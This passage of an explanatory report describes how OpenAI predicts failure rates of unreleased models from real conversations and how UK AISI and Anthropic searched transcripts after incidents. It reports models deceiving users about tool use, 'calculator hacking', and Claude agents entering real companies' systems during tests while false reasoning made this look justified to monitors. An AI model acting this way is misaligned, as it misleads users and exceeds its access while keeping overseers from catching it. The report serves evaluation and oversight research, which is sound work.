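One way to remove the cues is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues developed such a method at OpenAI, called deployment simulation:

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. A grading program, itself a language model, looks for about 20 kinds of failure, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each failure is the predicted rate.
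4. After release, the same program grades real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

They applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with users' identifying details removed. GPT-5.2 rarely recognised these tests as tests, and it mistook real conversations for tests about as often. Across 60 predictions for three releases, the predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

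Part of that agreement is easy to achieve, because some kinds of failure are much more common than others in every release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Deployment simulation was more accurate than this assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and no better on average. It was more useful when rates changed, correctly predicting the direction in 84% of cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For the kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, it was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for those tests, which use prompts selected because they had caused trouble before.

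The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Although the test environment used real conversations, it had its own sim-to-real gap because its software differed from the software that customers used. These differences caused most of the error. Without them, the largest error for any kind of failure would have been a factor of about 2.5.

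The gap between simulation and reality is harder to close for agents that use tools. To replay an agent's work, engineers would have to restore every file and website to its earlier state, and an untested model with access to live systems could cause the harm they want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI staff had given to a coding agent. They then showed a judging model pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only versions of online services. Another judge might still detect differences that this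 one missed.

The predictions also depend on people using the new model as they used the old one. If a new model gains the ability to operate a bank account, old conversations contain no examples of that use. Rare failures can also be missed, since a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. And because the same program grades the test and the real conversations, the two failure rates can agree perfectly even when both leave out failures that the program cannot detect.

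Outside researchers can use public conversations if they don't have access to a company's private ones. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

### Reviewing records after the event

Developers also search records of what agents have already done. After the July incident, UK AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, iTnews reports. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search that Anthropic ran after separate incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment online.

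Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement-learning environments. An automatic scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

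The transcripts came from Anthropic's internal testing and training, so the result does not measure how often failures occur in customers' use. The result also depends on how well the reviewing model recognises harm when the agent describes its actions as legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of the four incidents, Anthropic's program for checking transcripts afterwards would probably not have raised an alarm, because the agent's false reasoning made its actions look justified.
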